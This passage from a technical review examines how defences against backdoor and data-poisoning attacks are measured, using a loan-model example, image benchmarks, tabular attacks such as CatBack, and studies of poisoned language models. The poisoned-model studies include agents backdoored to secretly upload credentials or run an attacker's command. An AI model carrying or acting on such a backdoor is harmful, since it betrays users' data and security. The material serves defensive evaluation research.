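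A second correction accounts for triggered inputs that a clean model would also assign to the target class. Dey and Islam trained a network on correct labels and found that it classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer and 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. After their best filter, 24.3% of triggered dogs were still classified as cats, but about six points of that may be ordinary confusion between the two classes.

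Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, propose reporting the difference:

attack success rate difference = |rate for the poisoned model − rate for a clean model|

The poisoned model and a clean model receive the same triggered inputs. In one attack, the attacker triggers the backdoor by rewriting sentences in a particular style, such as that of the Bible. On a two-class sentiment task, a poisoned model gave these sentences the target label 95% of the time, but a clean model also did so 80% of the time. On a hate-speech task with poetry as the style, the rates were 90.0% and 88.6%, so the backdoor added only 1.4 percentage points. With a conventional inserted trigger on the sentiment task, the rates were 100% for the poisoned model and 9% for the clean one.

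Shen and colleagues found two reasons for the clean models' high rates. Some rewritten sentences looked unlike anything in the training data. In others, the rewriting had changed the meaning, so the target label was correct. Similarly, a clean model may have good reason to assess a loan application differently once the applicant asks for a 60-month term.

Suppose a clean model approves 42 of the 100 triggered defaulters. The attack then raises the approval rate by 53 percentage points before the defence and by 18 after it. If a defence pushed the rate well below 42%, that would suggest the model had started to reject applicants because they have the trigger's combination of values, so it should not be counted as a further success.

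*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses another rule and counts only inputs that the backdoored model classifies correctly without the trigger. Assume that the trigger never turns an approval into a rejection. Before the defence, the loan model recognises 60 defaulters, and the trigger changes its answer for 55 of them. After the defence, it recognises 45, and the trigger changes its answer for five. The same defence therefore has four possible results:

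| Triggered inputs counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 99.5% | 93.0% |
| The 100 defaulters | 95% | 60% |
| The 100 defaulters, minus the clean model's rate | 53 points | 18 points |
| Defaulters the model recognises without the trigger | 92% | 11% |

The 11% figure makes the defence look better than it is. After the defence, the model wrongly approves 15 more defaulters even without the trigger, and this rule doesn't count them. The 18-point figure includes them, but readers can't tell from it that most of the remaining problem has nothing to do with the trigger.

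### Losses that overall accuracy hides

Clean accuracy doesn't reveal those 15 defaulters either. The loan model went from recognising 60% of defaulters to 45%, but it also correctly approved ten more good borrowers, so overall accuracy fell by only half a point. A lender would probably lose money as a result, because one default usually costs more than the interest on one good loan.

Song and colleagues studied this problem in image models. Let *R*_c be the change in accuracy for class *c*, and *w*_c that class's share of the test inputs. Then

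change in overall accuracy = Σ *w*_c *R*_c

A loss in one class can have little or no effect on this sum. In dilution, one of *C* equally sized classes loses *δ* points while the others stay the same, so overall accuracy falls by only *δ*/*C*. For example, a 25-point loss in one of 100 classes lowers it by 0.25 points. In compensation, another class of the same size gains *δ* points, and overall accuracy doesn't change.

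A repair can do very well on the usual measures and still badly damage one class. Song and colleagues used D3 to repair a CIFAR-100 model that had a backdoor with a different trigger for each image (the Input-Aware attack). The repair cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy in each of three repetitions.

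Song and colleagues summarise such losses by reporting the largest loss in any class and the average loss in the worst-affected fifth of classes. The table gives some of their results, with changes in percentage points.

| Dataset | Attack | Repair | Attack success rate after repair | Change in overall accuracy | Average loss, worst fifth of classes | Loss, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
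| CIFAR-10 | Patch | ANP | 5.1% | −1.2 | 8.8 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | ANP | 5.7% | −1.9 | 12.4 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Input-Aware | D3 | 0.05% | +0.7 | 11.1 | 25.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Input-Aware | Fine-Pruning | 8.4% | +5.2 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
| Traffic signs | Input-Aware | I-BAU | 0.9% | +0.7 | 6.6 | 25.2 |

The class that lost 52 points was the attacker's target class, perhaps because ANP removed neurons that the backdoor shared with it. But checking only the target class is not enough, because in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class was never the worst affected. Different repairs also tended to damage different classes.

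Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and the worst of 100 classes will look bad even if a repair does no real harm. But a loss of about 25 points in all three repetitions is hard to explain by chance.

Averaging the accuracy of all classes equally made little difference on traffic signs, because each of the 43 classes still has little weight in the average. It works better for a lender with two classes. In the loan example, the average falls from 77.5% to 70.6%. The lender can calculate it without knowing the trigger, and can do the same for smaller groups, such as tenants with long loans. Song and colleagues studied only classes of images and left such subgroups to future work.

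### Running the defence on a model with no backdoor

Fine-Pruning's gain of more than five points in the table is surprising for a method that removes parts of a network. An apparent gain can mean the model was poorly trained before the repair. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found this problem in BackdoorBench.

Training usually ends with a gradual reduction of the learning rate, which lets the model converge. BackdoorBench trains its CIFAR models for 100 epochs, but its settings for three attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware) placed the first reduction at epoch 100, when training was already over. Those settings came from the attacks' original code, which trained for 600 to 1,000 epochs.

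Fine-tuning one of these models partly makes up for the training it missed, so accuracy rises and the defence appears to improve the model. To separate this effect from the removal of a backdoor, Xu and colleagues trained a twin for each poisoned model, with the same settings and random seed but practically no poison. (BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so a twin had up to ten poisoned images among 50,000, and the researchers used it only if the attack success rate stayed below 5%.) They then ran the same defence on both models:

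cost on the poisoned model = (its accuracy before) − (its accuracy after)

cost on the twin = (the twin's accuracy before) − (the twin's accuracy after)

They call the cost on the twin the tare, after the weight of an empty container.

Whether a defence appeared to help depended on the learning-rate schedule, not the attack. In the WaNet experiment, which used a faulty schedule, fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD raised the twin's accuracy by 1.8 points on average, although it had no backdoor to remove. With a normal schedule, the twin started at 94.2% instead of 91.5%, and the same defences lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points. In the patch attack, the defences lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on average with the original schedule but raised it by 2.1 with the faulty one.

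BackdoorBench's rating hides the problem because it counts any gain in accuracy as zero. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers proposing defences and found two whose claims of repair without loss of accuracy depended on the undertrained models. One of them, CGD, reported accuracy 3.4 points higher than that of the undefended WaNet model. When Xu and colleagues reran CGD, about two thirds of its gain also appeared on the twin. The error doesn't affect how defences rank against the same attack, because they all start from the same model.

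The next table shows how much the defences lowered accuracy, in percentage points, for the patch attack on models that BackdoorBench had trained normally. Most figures are averages over eleven runs.

| Defence | Cost on the poisoned model | Cost on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
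| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 |

Seven of the eight defences lowered the twin's score by between 0.13 and 5.70 points. The eighth, ABL, lowered it so much that the twin was useless, and the drop was even larger than in the earlier test on unpoisoned images.

For a lender that merely suspects a backdoor, the cost on the twin may be the more useful figure. If the probability of a backdoor is *p*, the expected cost of a defence is

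(1 − *p*) × (cost on the twin) + *p* × (cost on the poisoned model)

With a 1% chance of a backdoor, using I-BAU would lead to an average loss of 5.68 points, nearly all of it from cases with no backdoor. Published benchmarks normally report only the loss when a backdoor is certain to be present (*p* = 1).

Comparing a poisoned model with its unpoisoned twin doesn't isolate the effect of removing the backdoor on accuracy, because the poisoned models in these tests started about two points lower. I-BAU reduced the twin's accuracy from 93.7% to 88.0% and the poisoned model's from 91.7% to 87.8%. The poisoned model therefore lost less accuracy but still ended 0.2 points lower.

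Across the seven defences other than ABL, poisoning added 0.4 points to the accuracy lost to the defence when measured by the falls in accuracy, and 2.4 points when measured by the final accuracies. Xu and colleagues couldn't determine how much of either figure came from removing the backdoor. When they lowered a clean model's starting accuracy, the apparent extra accuracy loss could be positive or negative, depending on how they lowered it. They therefore publish the twin's accuracy loss beside the usual figure without subtracting one from the other.

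These drops in accuracy also depend on the amount of trusted data and the choice of settings. In a separate test on models without a backdoor, Fine-Pruning lowered accuracy by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.3 points with all of it. BackdoorBench sets ANP's pruning threshold by checking the attack success rate on test data, which a real defender can't do. With a rule that didn't use this information, ANP's drop in accuracy on the twin rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points. Even with the original rule, ANP's results varied so much between runs that the 95% interval for its average drop was 0.4 to 4.6 points.

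All of this evidence comes from small images and a few types of neural network. The twin comparison would also work with gradient-boosted trees and a table of loan records, provided the researcher starts from records known to be clean.

### What to expect from a paper

A paper that proposes a defence should give the following figures, averaged over several runs and with their spread:

- the attack success rate before and after the defence, for inputs outside the target class, next to a clean model's rate on the same inputs
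- robust accuracy, if there are more than two classes
- clean accuracy before and after, with the result for the worst-affected class
- the accuracy of a never-poisoned model before and after the same defence, a check that Abad and colleagues also recommend
- for a filter, the true and false positive rates, the number of genuine records deleted, and the attack success rate after retraining
- the amount of trusted data, and how the researchers chose the settings without using the trigger
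- the running time, compared with ordinary training on the same hardware
- for a defence with a proof, certified accuracy at a stated number of poisoned records.

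## How results change with the dataset, the attack and the attacker

A defence can score well on all of these measures in one test and fail in another. In November 2025, Abad and colleagues examined how researchers had tested the defences in 183 papers, then ran 16 published defences under one shared set of conditions.

### What researchers had tested

Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The most common attacks, both from 2017, were BadNets, which adds a visible patch, and Blended, which adds a faint overlay.

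About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, and about 5% reported running time.

Only 9 of the 183 papers measured how well the attack was hidden. This matters because an attack that is hard to detect with one kind of defence may be easy to detect with another. WaNet warps an image so slightly that people don't notice, but the poisoned images stand out in a network's internal representations. The adaptive blend attack by Qi and colleagues changes images in a way people can notice, but the poisoned images don't stand out in those representations.

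### The same defences on harder data

For their own experiments, Abad and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. They trained three convolutional networks, the usual type for images, and a vision transformer, a newer design. They tested five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor uses a specially computed pattern as its trigger, and Narcissus was the only clean-label attack. The poisoning rates were 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and every defence ran with the default settings in its published code. The more than 3,000 experiments took over 170 days of computing time.

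One of the defences was Meta-Sift (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), which is based on the idea that a model trained on clean records fits poisoned ones badly. It looks for the split of the data in which a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other, and keeps the records most likely to belong to the clean part.

The table gives results for six of the defences, averaged over attacks and networks. The accuracy ranges cover all five poisoning rates, and the attack success ranges cover the four rates above zero. With no attack and no defence, average accuracy was 80% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

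| Defence | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success | ImageNet-1K: accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 47–69% | 41–95% | 0.1–16% | 84–98% |
| NAD | 62–68% | 21–33% | 0.1% | 43–50% |
| PDB | 61–72% | 21–37% | Failed | Failed |
| I-BAU | 38–40% | 25–26% | 1–2% | 0.1–4% |
| Scale-Up | 56–63% | 49–84% | 17–20% | 79–99.7% |
| Meta-Sift | 9–13% | 8–68% | 71% | 0.1–1.4% |

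On MNIST, NAD and PDB kept accuracy above 90% and attack success below 20%. On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift stopped the attacks and kept the networks accurate. After NAD, networks did no better than guessing among the 1,000 classes. I-BAU's low attack success rates mean little because its networks got at least 98% of ordinary images wrong.

Meta-Sift severely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100. A likely reason is that Zeng and colleagues designed it to find a small trusted set for other defences to use, not a complete training set. In one comparison, they selected 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. A set of that size would contain an average of only ten images per CIFAR-100 class.

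Pretraining may also partly explain Meta-Sift's success on ImageNet-1K. The undefended transformer reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is difficult without pretraining on a larger dataset. If the ImageNet-1K networks were pretrained too, they could probably recognise many of the classes before Meta-Sift selected any data. The ImageNet-1K test was also easier than it looks, because Narcissus and AdvDoor succeeded less than 2% of the time on undefended networks. Meta-Sift therefore had only BadNets, Blended and WaNet to stop.

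### Why Spectral Signatures got worse

On CIFAR-100, average attack success after the Spectral Signatures defence was 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 64% at 1%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. Part of this increase is probably because the attacks themselves get stronger with more poisoned data. Even without a defence, the WaNet attack succeeded less than half the time on average, and it presumably did worst at the lowest poisoning rates.

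The number of classes probably matters as well. Each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, so if an attacker mislabels 1% of all the images as one target class, about half the images with that label are poisoned. If the attacker mislabels 20%, about 95% of the images with that label are poisoned. The poisoned images then largely determine the class average, so Spectral Signatures may remove genuine images and keep the poisoned ones.

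In the loan table, the same 1% poisoning rate affects only 1.1% of the "repaid" class, so the CIFAR-100 results don't predict how well the filter would work on loans.

### Harm without an attack, and luck

Several defences damaged models that had no backdoor. On unpoisoned CIFAR-100, where undefended networks averaged 80%, accuracy was 69% with Spectral Signatures, 40% with I-BAU and 13% with Meta-Sift. It stayed at 80% with ABL, although ABL had lowered accuracy by 33 points in the twin test by Xu and colleagues. But on ImageNet-1K, the accuracy of models trained with ABL fell from 70% with no poison to 0.2% when 0.5% of the images were poisoned.

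The type of network also affected the results. Trap and Replace confines a backdoor to one part of a network, which the defender then replaces. On CIFAR-100, it cut attack success to about 7% with one of the convolutional networks but only to 51% with the transformer. Simple attacks also sometimes succeeded. BadNets, the oldest attack in the study, still had a 94% success rate against a filter called Compatibility Clustering.

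Some differences between results were due to chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. A defence that looks effective in a single run may therefore do worse when the experiment is repeated.

These experiments cover only images, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably understate what several defences can do. But the default settings may be fairly realistic for attack success, because a lender can't tune a defence against a trigger it doesn't know.

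### What an adaptive test must include

Abad and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include an adaptive attacker, but the attack has to target the assumption on which the defence depends. Qi and colleagues did this by adding images that carried the trigger but kept their true labels, which kept the poisoned images from forming a separate group. Changing the shape of a trigger patch would not have tested that assumption.

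The attack must also work when there is no defence. Otherwise, the defence gets credit for stopping an attack that would have failed anyway. On MNIST, for example, Narcissus succeeded less than 1% of the time against undefended networks.

Tests of a defence should give the attacker the same powers as the real threat. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers mostly test defences at poisoning rates of 5% or less, because an outsider has to avoid notice. But a dishonest contractor who builds the model can poison most or all of the training data. A lender that buys a model therefore needs evidence from tests at much higher poisoning rates than a lender worried about poisoning by its own applicants.

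The defender should choose a defence's settings before seeing the attack. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, tuned defences on CIFAR-10 and applied them unchanged to German traffic signs. They also planted several backdoors in the same dataset, each with its own target class, since a large dataset may attract more than one attacker.

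The networks learned all the backdoors with little loss of accuracy. The older defences left an average attack success rate of 64% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on traffic signs. Even Spectral Signatures, the best of them on CIFAR-10, left three attacks working almost every time. An attack can also work better alongside others. On traffic signs, a one-pixel trigger failed completely by itself but succeeded more than 90% of the time when the other attacks were present.

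Alex and colleagues' own defence, BaDLoss, makes no assumption about whether poisoned records are easy or hard to learn. It records each training example's loss over 30 epochs and compares the curve with those of 250 trusted examples. It then removes the 40% of examples whose curves differ most and retrains the network. This cut average attack success to 8% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on traffic signs. But on the loan table it would remove 12,000 records, which could easily include rare but genuine defaulters.

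A realistic test should also put some poison in the trusted data. Zeng and colleagues measured how much it takes to break several defences:

| Defence | Poison in the trusted data | Measure | With clean trusted data | With the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based image detector | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3% |
| Meta Neural Analysis | 10 of 1,000 | AUC | 0.999 | 0.63 |
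| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 13% | 82% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 19% | 63% |

If 1% of the loans are the attacker's and the lender's staff pick 300 at random for their trusted data, those 300 will include three of the attacker's on average. In a clean-label attack, all three would pass the staff's checks. I-BAU failed when slightly less than 1% of its trusted data was poisoned.

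### Should tests count shares or records?

Most of these tests measure an attack's strength by its poisoning rate. For language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a bigger dataset was not safer, even though the same number of poisoned records makes up a smaller share of it. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

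The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016% without weakening the attack. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

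*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a more complex backdoor, which makes an AI agent secretly upload the user's credentials. Its 161 fine-tuning runs varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half the data. It usually took hold with about 1,000 or more.

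Close to this threshold, attack success again depended heavily on chance, ranging from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random seed. The share of poison still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger.

No single number of poisoned documents is enough for every attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the text used to train language models from scratch, then trained the models further on clean data to turn them into agents. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run the attacker's command. With 250 poisoned documents, it never worked at any of the three model sizes tested.

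Even with 50,000 poisoned documents, results varied widely between models when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Given 32 attempts at each prompt, the smallest model produced the command at least once for 0.6% of prompts, the middle one for 21% and the largest for 0.8%. The smallest model had the lowest success rate even though poisoned documents made up the largest share of its training data. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the variation may be chance, but neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share predicts these results well.

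The effect of clean data can also depend on how the model is trained. In one *Pick your Poison* test, doubling the clean data stopped an attack when each training step used the whole dataset, but the attack still partly worked when each step used a small random batch, as is usual.

### When clean data helps the attacker

Adding clean records can make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 examples intended to make it answer in German whenever the user was called Michael. With these examples alone, the model never answered Michael in German. After they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task with other names or none, it did so 72% of the time.

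Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show whether the behaviour belongs to the task or to the trigger. Clean examples of the same task settle the question, because they have neither the trigger nor the behaviour. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor on a scale from 0 to 1 is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*_c))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The number of poisoned examples still matters, because with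 only 500 of them *L* can't exceed 0.25 however much clean data there is.

The same thing happened with a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. When they put the patch on other digits, the model classified 10% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4, that figure rose to 61%. On the digits 0 to 4 themselves, the patch almost always worked, both before and after the addition. The clean data had extended the backdoor to digits the attacker never poisoned.

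A lender that buys a portfolio of old loans might find nothing by training a trial model on the portfolio alone, even if the same records would create a backdoor once combined with the lender's own. The lender should train the trial model on the combined table.

### What to report instead

The poisoning rate is still useful for attacks that lower a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how a language model's performance on clean text worsens as the share of corrupted text grows. For backdoors, testers should report the number of poisoned records as well as their share of the dataset and of the target class. Certificates for voting ensembles are already stated as a number of records.

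None of these experiments used gradient-boosted trees, but there is reason to expect the number of poisoned records to matter there too. Suppose one branch of a tree contains only tenants with 60-month home-improvement loans, the combination used as the trigger. The branch's prediction depends mainly on the records in it. If the lender's table grew from 30,000 loans to 300,000, the attacker's 300 records would fall from 1% of the table to 0.1%, but the branch would contain the same records as before if none of the new loans had that combination. Only genuine borrowers with the combination, especially those who defaulted, would dilute the poison.

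*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned record can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear models and a common type of neural network. The attacker needs to know only a few general properties of the data, such as its size and range, not the individual records. The attack is possible under the proof's conditions, but the proof does not show that one odd loan application is likely to plant a backdoor in a typical lender's model.

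## Backdoor attacks on tabular data and the defences tried against them

Gradient-boosted trees can learn backdoors too. Researchers have planted backdoors in XGBoost models trained on loan, bank customer and census data, often by changing 1% of the training data or less. There is less evidence about defences. Most tests adapt a method from image research to a neural network for tabular data and don't cover the tree models that many businesses use.

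### What is different about a table

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, describe several ways tables differ from images. All the pixels in an image share one scale, but each column of a loan table has its own range and meaning, so a repayment term of 7,000 months would stand out. Categories are mutually exclusive, so an applicant can't be half tenant and half owner. The columns also have no natural order, so a trigger in a table has no shape that a defender could crop, blur or paint over.

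A single column can also determine a model's prediction. If an applicant's missed payments rise from zero to six, a clean model may well switch from "repaid" to "defaulted". A defender who searches for small changes that flip many predictions will therefore find such columns even in a model without a backdoor.

Many business tables, like the lender's, also have only two classes of very unequal size, and boosted trees have no internal representations or neurons for a defence to examine.

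### The first attacks and defences

Pleiter and colleagues attacked three neural networks designed for tables (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer) as well as XGBoost. One of their datasets contained 589,000 loans with 68 columns. Their simplest trigger set a single column to a value 10% beyond its normal range, which a lender could catch with a basic range check. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the trigger worked almost every time on the three networks, whichever column they chose, with one exception.

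Their less visible trigger set three important columns to their most common values, in a combination that no clean record contained. This resembles the loan trigger of purpose, term and housing status. The less visible trigger needed more poison, up to 3% of the records, but on the loan data it succeeded 100% of the time against XGBoost. The simple trigger did too, whether its labels were false or correct.

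A trigger can be a pattern of missing entries rather than a value. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used such a trigger to attack models of electronic health records in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*. In a loan table, the equivalent might be an unusual set of blank fields, which a range check would not detect.

Pleiter and colleagues then tried three defences. Spectral Signatures, which looks for records with unusual internal representations, was the most successful. With TabNet, it clearly separated poisoned from clean records in most tests. It failed on the HIGGS physics dataset when the trigger used common values, probably because those values already led a clean model to predict the target class.

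An adaptive attacker got past the filter in most cases by using the most common values among records of the target class instead of the most common values in the whole table. On forest cover data, the poisoned records were still distinguishable, but some clean classes now looked just as suspicious.

Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are barely active on clean data and retrains the rest, also worked in the one setting tested. On the forest data, it cut the attack success rate of a one-column trigger from 99.7% to 4.2%, while accuracy fell from 95.4% to 92.1%. But the researchers kept pruning until the backdoor disappeared, which meant removing half the neurons in the pruned layers. They had to know the trigger to tell when to stop.

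The third defence searched for the trigger by trying many values in each column, but it found too many candidates. On the forest data, high elevations made even a clean model consistently predict the same class. On the loan data, one value in the "sub-grade" column made a clean model predict the same outcome for more than 90% of applicants. When the real trigger used two columns, changing either one alone didn't always activate it, so the search was more likely to find a column that naturally had a strong influence on predictions.

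### CatBack, an attack on every type of column

The attack in *CatBack* can alter numerical and categorical values together. It shifts every poisoned record in the same direction, keeps each value within its column's normal range and changes the label to the target class. The records start with different values and still differ after the shift, so a defender can't look for one repeated combination. The attack also favours values close to the most common ones in each column.

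The table shows how often the attack worked when the attacker poisoned 1% of the data for the three networks that Pleiter and colleagues used. The last column gives results at a poisoning rate of 2% for Google's AutoML, a commercial service that prepares the data and trains a model automatically.

| Dataset | Records | Classes | Networks | XGBoost | Google AutoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 32,561 | 2 | 83–99% | 99% | 98% |
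| Bank marketing | 11,162 | 2 | 85–99% | 94–95% | 97% |
| Forest cover | about 580,000 | 7 | 99.9–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Card fraud | 284,807 | 2 | 99.7–99.99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| HIGGS | 11 million | 2 | 95–100% | 100% | 100% |

(The bank marketing range omits one result printed as 10%, which is probably a misprint for 100%, since the same attack succeeded every time at 2%.)

The backdoored models were nearly as accurate on clean data as unpoisoned models. Google's service gave no warning about the data or the backdoor, although its automatic data preparation includes cleaning and outlier detection.

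The attacker didn't need access to the XGBoost model, because the trigger the researchers designed using TabNet also worked on XGBoost. When the attacker could see only a tenth of the data and the poisoning rate was 2%, the attack still succeeded against XGBoost 95% of the time on the census data and 83% of the time on the bank marketing data.

Boosted trees may not need such an elaborate trigger. In the same paper, fixed random values in a few columns succeeded more than 99.7% of the time on XGBoost for all five datasets. Pleiter and colleagues' trigger of three common values was less reliable. With 2% of the data poisoned, it worked 99% of the time on the bank marketing data but only 19% of the time on the census data.

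These tests changed the columns directly, whether or not a person could present the altered record. The census data poisoning, for example, changed columns such as race and family relationship. A loan applicant would struggle to use a trigger that also changed their credit bureau score. The results apply more directly to someone who can change data in the lender's systems while the model is in use.

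### Filters against CatBack

The defence tests used a 2% poisoning rate and a large shift, which the researchers considered the worst setting for the attacker. They first ran two common outlier detectors on the poisoned tables. Isolation Forest flags records that are easy to separate from the rest, and DBSCAN flags records that don't belong to a dense group. The last column shows how many poisoned records each detector would have caught by flagging the same number of records at random.

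| Detector and dataset | Poisoned records caught | Clean records flagged | Caught by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest, census | 0 of 520 | 520 | 10 |
| Isolation Forest, forest cover | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 | 186 |
| DBSCAN, census | 94 of 520 | 14,204 | 285 |
| DBSCAN, forest cover | 2,123 of 9,296 | 63,079 | 1,304 |

In three of the four tests, the detector did worse than chance, probably because the attack pulls poisoned records towards common values, so they look more ordinary than many genuine ones. DBSCAN did somewhat better than chance on the forest data, but flagged about 30 clean records for each poisoned one. On the census data, it flagged more than half of the clean records.

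Spectral Signatures did better, but still failed in more than 75% of cases (*CatBack* elsewhere says over 78%). It mostly succeeded on bank marketing, the smallest dataset. When the researchers made the shift smaller, detection became harder on bank marketing and failed completely for FT-Transformer on the forest data. Scores in the other classes often looked the same as in the target class, so the filter would also have removed many clean records.

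This result is much worse than the one Pleiter and colleagues obtained against their own triggers. Both papers evaluate the filter mainly by how well its scores separate the two groups, and neither reports the attack success rate after filtering and retraining. A partial failure may therefore matter more or less than it appears to.

### Fine-Pruning and retraining

*CatBack* reports pruning up to 90% of the neurons in certain layers and then fine-tuning each network for five epochs. The table shows the attack success rate and clean accuracy before and after this repair.

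| Dataset | FT-Transformer: attack success | FT-Transformer: accuracy | SAINT: attack success | SAINT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 99.6% → 25% | 86% → 85% | 93% → 84% | 86% → 88% |
| Bank marketing | 99.9% → 23% | 86% → 81% | 100% → 99.96% | 86% → 87% |
| Forest cover | 100% → 99% | 96% → 79% | 99.97% → 66% | 97% → 91% |
| Card fraud | 99.98% → 0.2% | 99.95% → 99.95% | 99.9% → 91% | 99.9% → 99.95% |
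| HIGGS | 100% → 64% | 84% → 77% | 99.95% → 78% | 81% → 79% |

The repair worked for FT-Transformer on the three smaller two-class datasets. The remaining 25% on the census data may not be due to a backdoor, because 24% of the people in that table belong to the target class. The backdoor survived in SAINT in every case. The researchers suggest that harder tasks involve more neurons, which makes the backdoor more difficult to isolate, but this wouldn't explain why it survived in SAINT on the small tables.

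The forest result for FT-Transformer contradicts Pleiter and colleagues' success with the same network and dataset. Their trigger used only one column, and they chose the stopping point by watching the attack success rate. Both differences make the defender's task easier.

Ordinary changes in the data might also weaken a backdoor. The researchers simulated this by altering a quarter of the columns in all the test records and in a quarter of the training records, then retraining. The attack success rate fell to 19% on the census data and 24% on the forest data with TabNet, but stayed at 99% and 92% with SAINT. They didn't repeat the experiment with XGBoost. They propose scheduled retraining as a possible way to remove triggers over time, but the results for SAINT make that a weak protection.

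Drift without retraining gave no protection. When the researchers replaced a random quarter of the values in each test record, clean accuracy fell to 50–70%, but the attack still succeeded 91–99% of the time.

### Why Neural Cleanse can't work with two classes

*CatBack* also reports that Neural Cleanse missed every backdoor. For four of the five datasets, this was certain before the test began. Neural Cleanse finds the smallest change that moves inputs into each class, then checks whether one class needs an abnormally small change. Suppose the two classes need changes of size *a* and *b*, with *a* smaller than *b*. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so both sizes lie (*b* − *a*)/2 away from it. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is then also (*b* − *a*)/2, and each class has

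anomaly index = ((*b* − *a*)/2) / (1.4826 × (*b* − *a*)/2) = 1/1.4826 = 0.6745

With two classes, the sizes cancel out of the index. If a change of size 1 makes the model classify every applicant as a good borrower, while the reverse takes a change of size 100, both classes still score 0.6745. The threshold is 2, so the method can never flag either class. (If the sizes are equal, the index is 0/0 and has no value.) With three classes, the index can exceed the threshold. For example, sizes of 10, 90 and 100 have a median of 90 and a MAD of 10, which gives the first class an index of 5.4.

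The published scores fit this calculation. *CatBack* lists 24 scores for two-class problems, half from backdoored models and half from clean ones. Of these, 23 lie between 0.664 and 0.686, and the other is 0.370. Programmers often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which could explain the scores below 0.6745 but not those above it, so the code must also differ from the formula in some other way.

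The forest data, which has seven classes, was the only test of whether Neural Cleanse could find the backdoor. It missed the backdoor in all three networks, which scored 0.003, 1.52 and 0.005. The clean TabNet model scored 1.91, so it looked more suspicious than the backdoored one.

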